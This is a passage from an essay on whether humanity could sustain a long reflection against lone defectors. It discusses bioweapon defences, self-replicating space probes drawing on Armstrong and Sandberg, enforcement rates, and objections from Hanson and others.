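Better defences could help. A defence that stops a share d of attempts has the same effect as reducing p to p × (1 − d). To give 10,000 actors the same half-life as ten, it would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

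Sotos doubts that defences against biological attacks could be this good for long. Each type of attack may need its own remedy. Unless people can be vaccinated beforehand, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the organism, and develop, test and distribute a treatment, possibly in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Leaders also have to decide in time to use the treatment. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the world could be exposed for a million years.

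That calculation assumes that researchers counter one attack at a time, which is too pessimistic if AI lets them work on many at once. Some defences also work against many attacks. Cleaner indoor air, for instance, would reduce the spread of most airborne germs, whoever made them. But a defence that blocks harm doesn't help when the irreversible step is disclosing a secret.

### Settling space before everyone is ready

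Space settlement is one of the main choices that a long reflection is meant to postpone. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that self-copying machines could make it much cheaper than it sounds. If so, a lone defector might be able to afford it.

Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn the material into more solar collectors, and send them into orbit around the sun. The new collectors supply energy for faster mining. If each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, the machines would take Mercury apart completely in about 31 years, and most of the work would happen in the last four.

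The collectors would then power the launch of small probes towards other galaxies. In one version, about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes would leave at 80% of the speed of light, two for each galaxy within reach. If each probe carried a 30-gram machine able to copy itself on arrival, launching them all would take the energy the sun emits in about six hours.

The estimate assumes that engineers can automate every stage and build a 30-gram machine that copies itself. With a 500-tonne machine, the launches would take 11,400 years of the sun's energy instead of six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust in space and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, even leaving our local group of galaxies could be difficult.

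Nobody could carry out the plan today. Another version of the plan uses 35-tonne fission probes, and launching even one would take more energy than the world now uses in a year. But the starting equipment is small compared with what it eventually builds, so the number of actors able to carry out the plan could rise quickly once the machines worked.

Armstrong and Sandberg expect that some groups would want to start colonizing space alone. These might include religious groups, space enthusiasts, people who want to spread happiness as widely as possible, and people who simply want to escape a dominant government. A few probes could be enough, and pursuers with the same top speed would never catch up.

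Armstrong and Sandberg think that a few escaped probes may not take over much of the universe, but that efforts to stop them might. The surest way to prevent escape would be to get everywhere first, so a government might send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe. The probes could leave the galaxies untouched and only enforce the ban, perhaps indefinitely. But sending them would be irreversible, and whoever programmed them would have decided what everyone else could do.

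A less drastic approach would be to prevent unauthorised launches. While humanity remains in one solar system, a swarm of solar collectors large enough for mass launches would be hard to hide. Small launches would be harder to detect, and policing them would become much more difficult once people lived around several stars.

### Whether a long reflection could last

The table uses the repeated model to give the share of attempts that enforcement must stop for restraint to have a 90% chance of lasting, if p is 1 in 10,000.

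| Actors | Reflection of 1,000 years | Reflection of five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | No enforcement needed |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 98% |

With 10,000 actors over 1,000 years, the authorities would have to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom concludes that the world would need real-time surveillance everywhere to be generally able to survive inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction. A government with that power could make its own values permanent, which is one of the outcomes a long reflection is supposed to prevent.

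Hanson thinks the reflection could lock in values even without a tyrant. He argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented disasters such as nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world devoted to discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal, so the reflection would change the values people were supposed to be examining. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why people who could keep up such a project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

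*The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the related concern that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. If people learn partly by trying new ways of living, a society that forbids most of them may have little new to reflect on.

These objections are strongest against a ban on all lasting change. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. A ban on launching self-copying probes would leave most people's lives as they were, and would need far less policing than a ban on new technologies or ways of living. Ord has also said that he didn't mean the long reflection as an exact proposal, according to *For A Deep Reflection*.

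That essay mainly replies that the reflection needn't be long. Citing work by the research organisation Forethought, it suggests that AI might eventually make more intellectual progress in a few years than humans could make in 1,000. With ten actors and a p of 1 in 10,000, cutting the reflection from 1,000 years to five would raise its chance of lasting from 37% to 99.5%. A shorter ban would also give people less time to get used to it.

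A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* objects that people who think for a long time without testing their ideas against the world are likely to go badly wrong. If every step of an argument is 99% reliable, a hundred-step argument is sound only 37% of the time. AI could check each step far more often than a person could, but people would still need time to understand the conclusions and decide whether they accepted them, and some experiments in how to live take a generation. If people simply deferred to the AI systems, a mistake the systems shared could become permanent.

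AI may speed up both reflection and the spread of the capability, so reflection also has to outpace that spread. If the cost of the forbidden step fell as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, a five-year reflection that started with ten actors would last 88% of the time. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, a five-year reflection would almost never last, but a one-year reflection still would 99% of the time.
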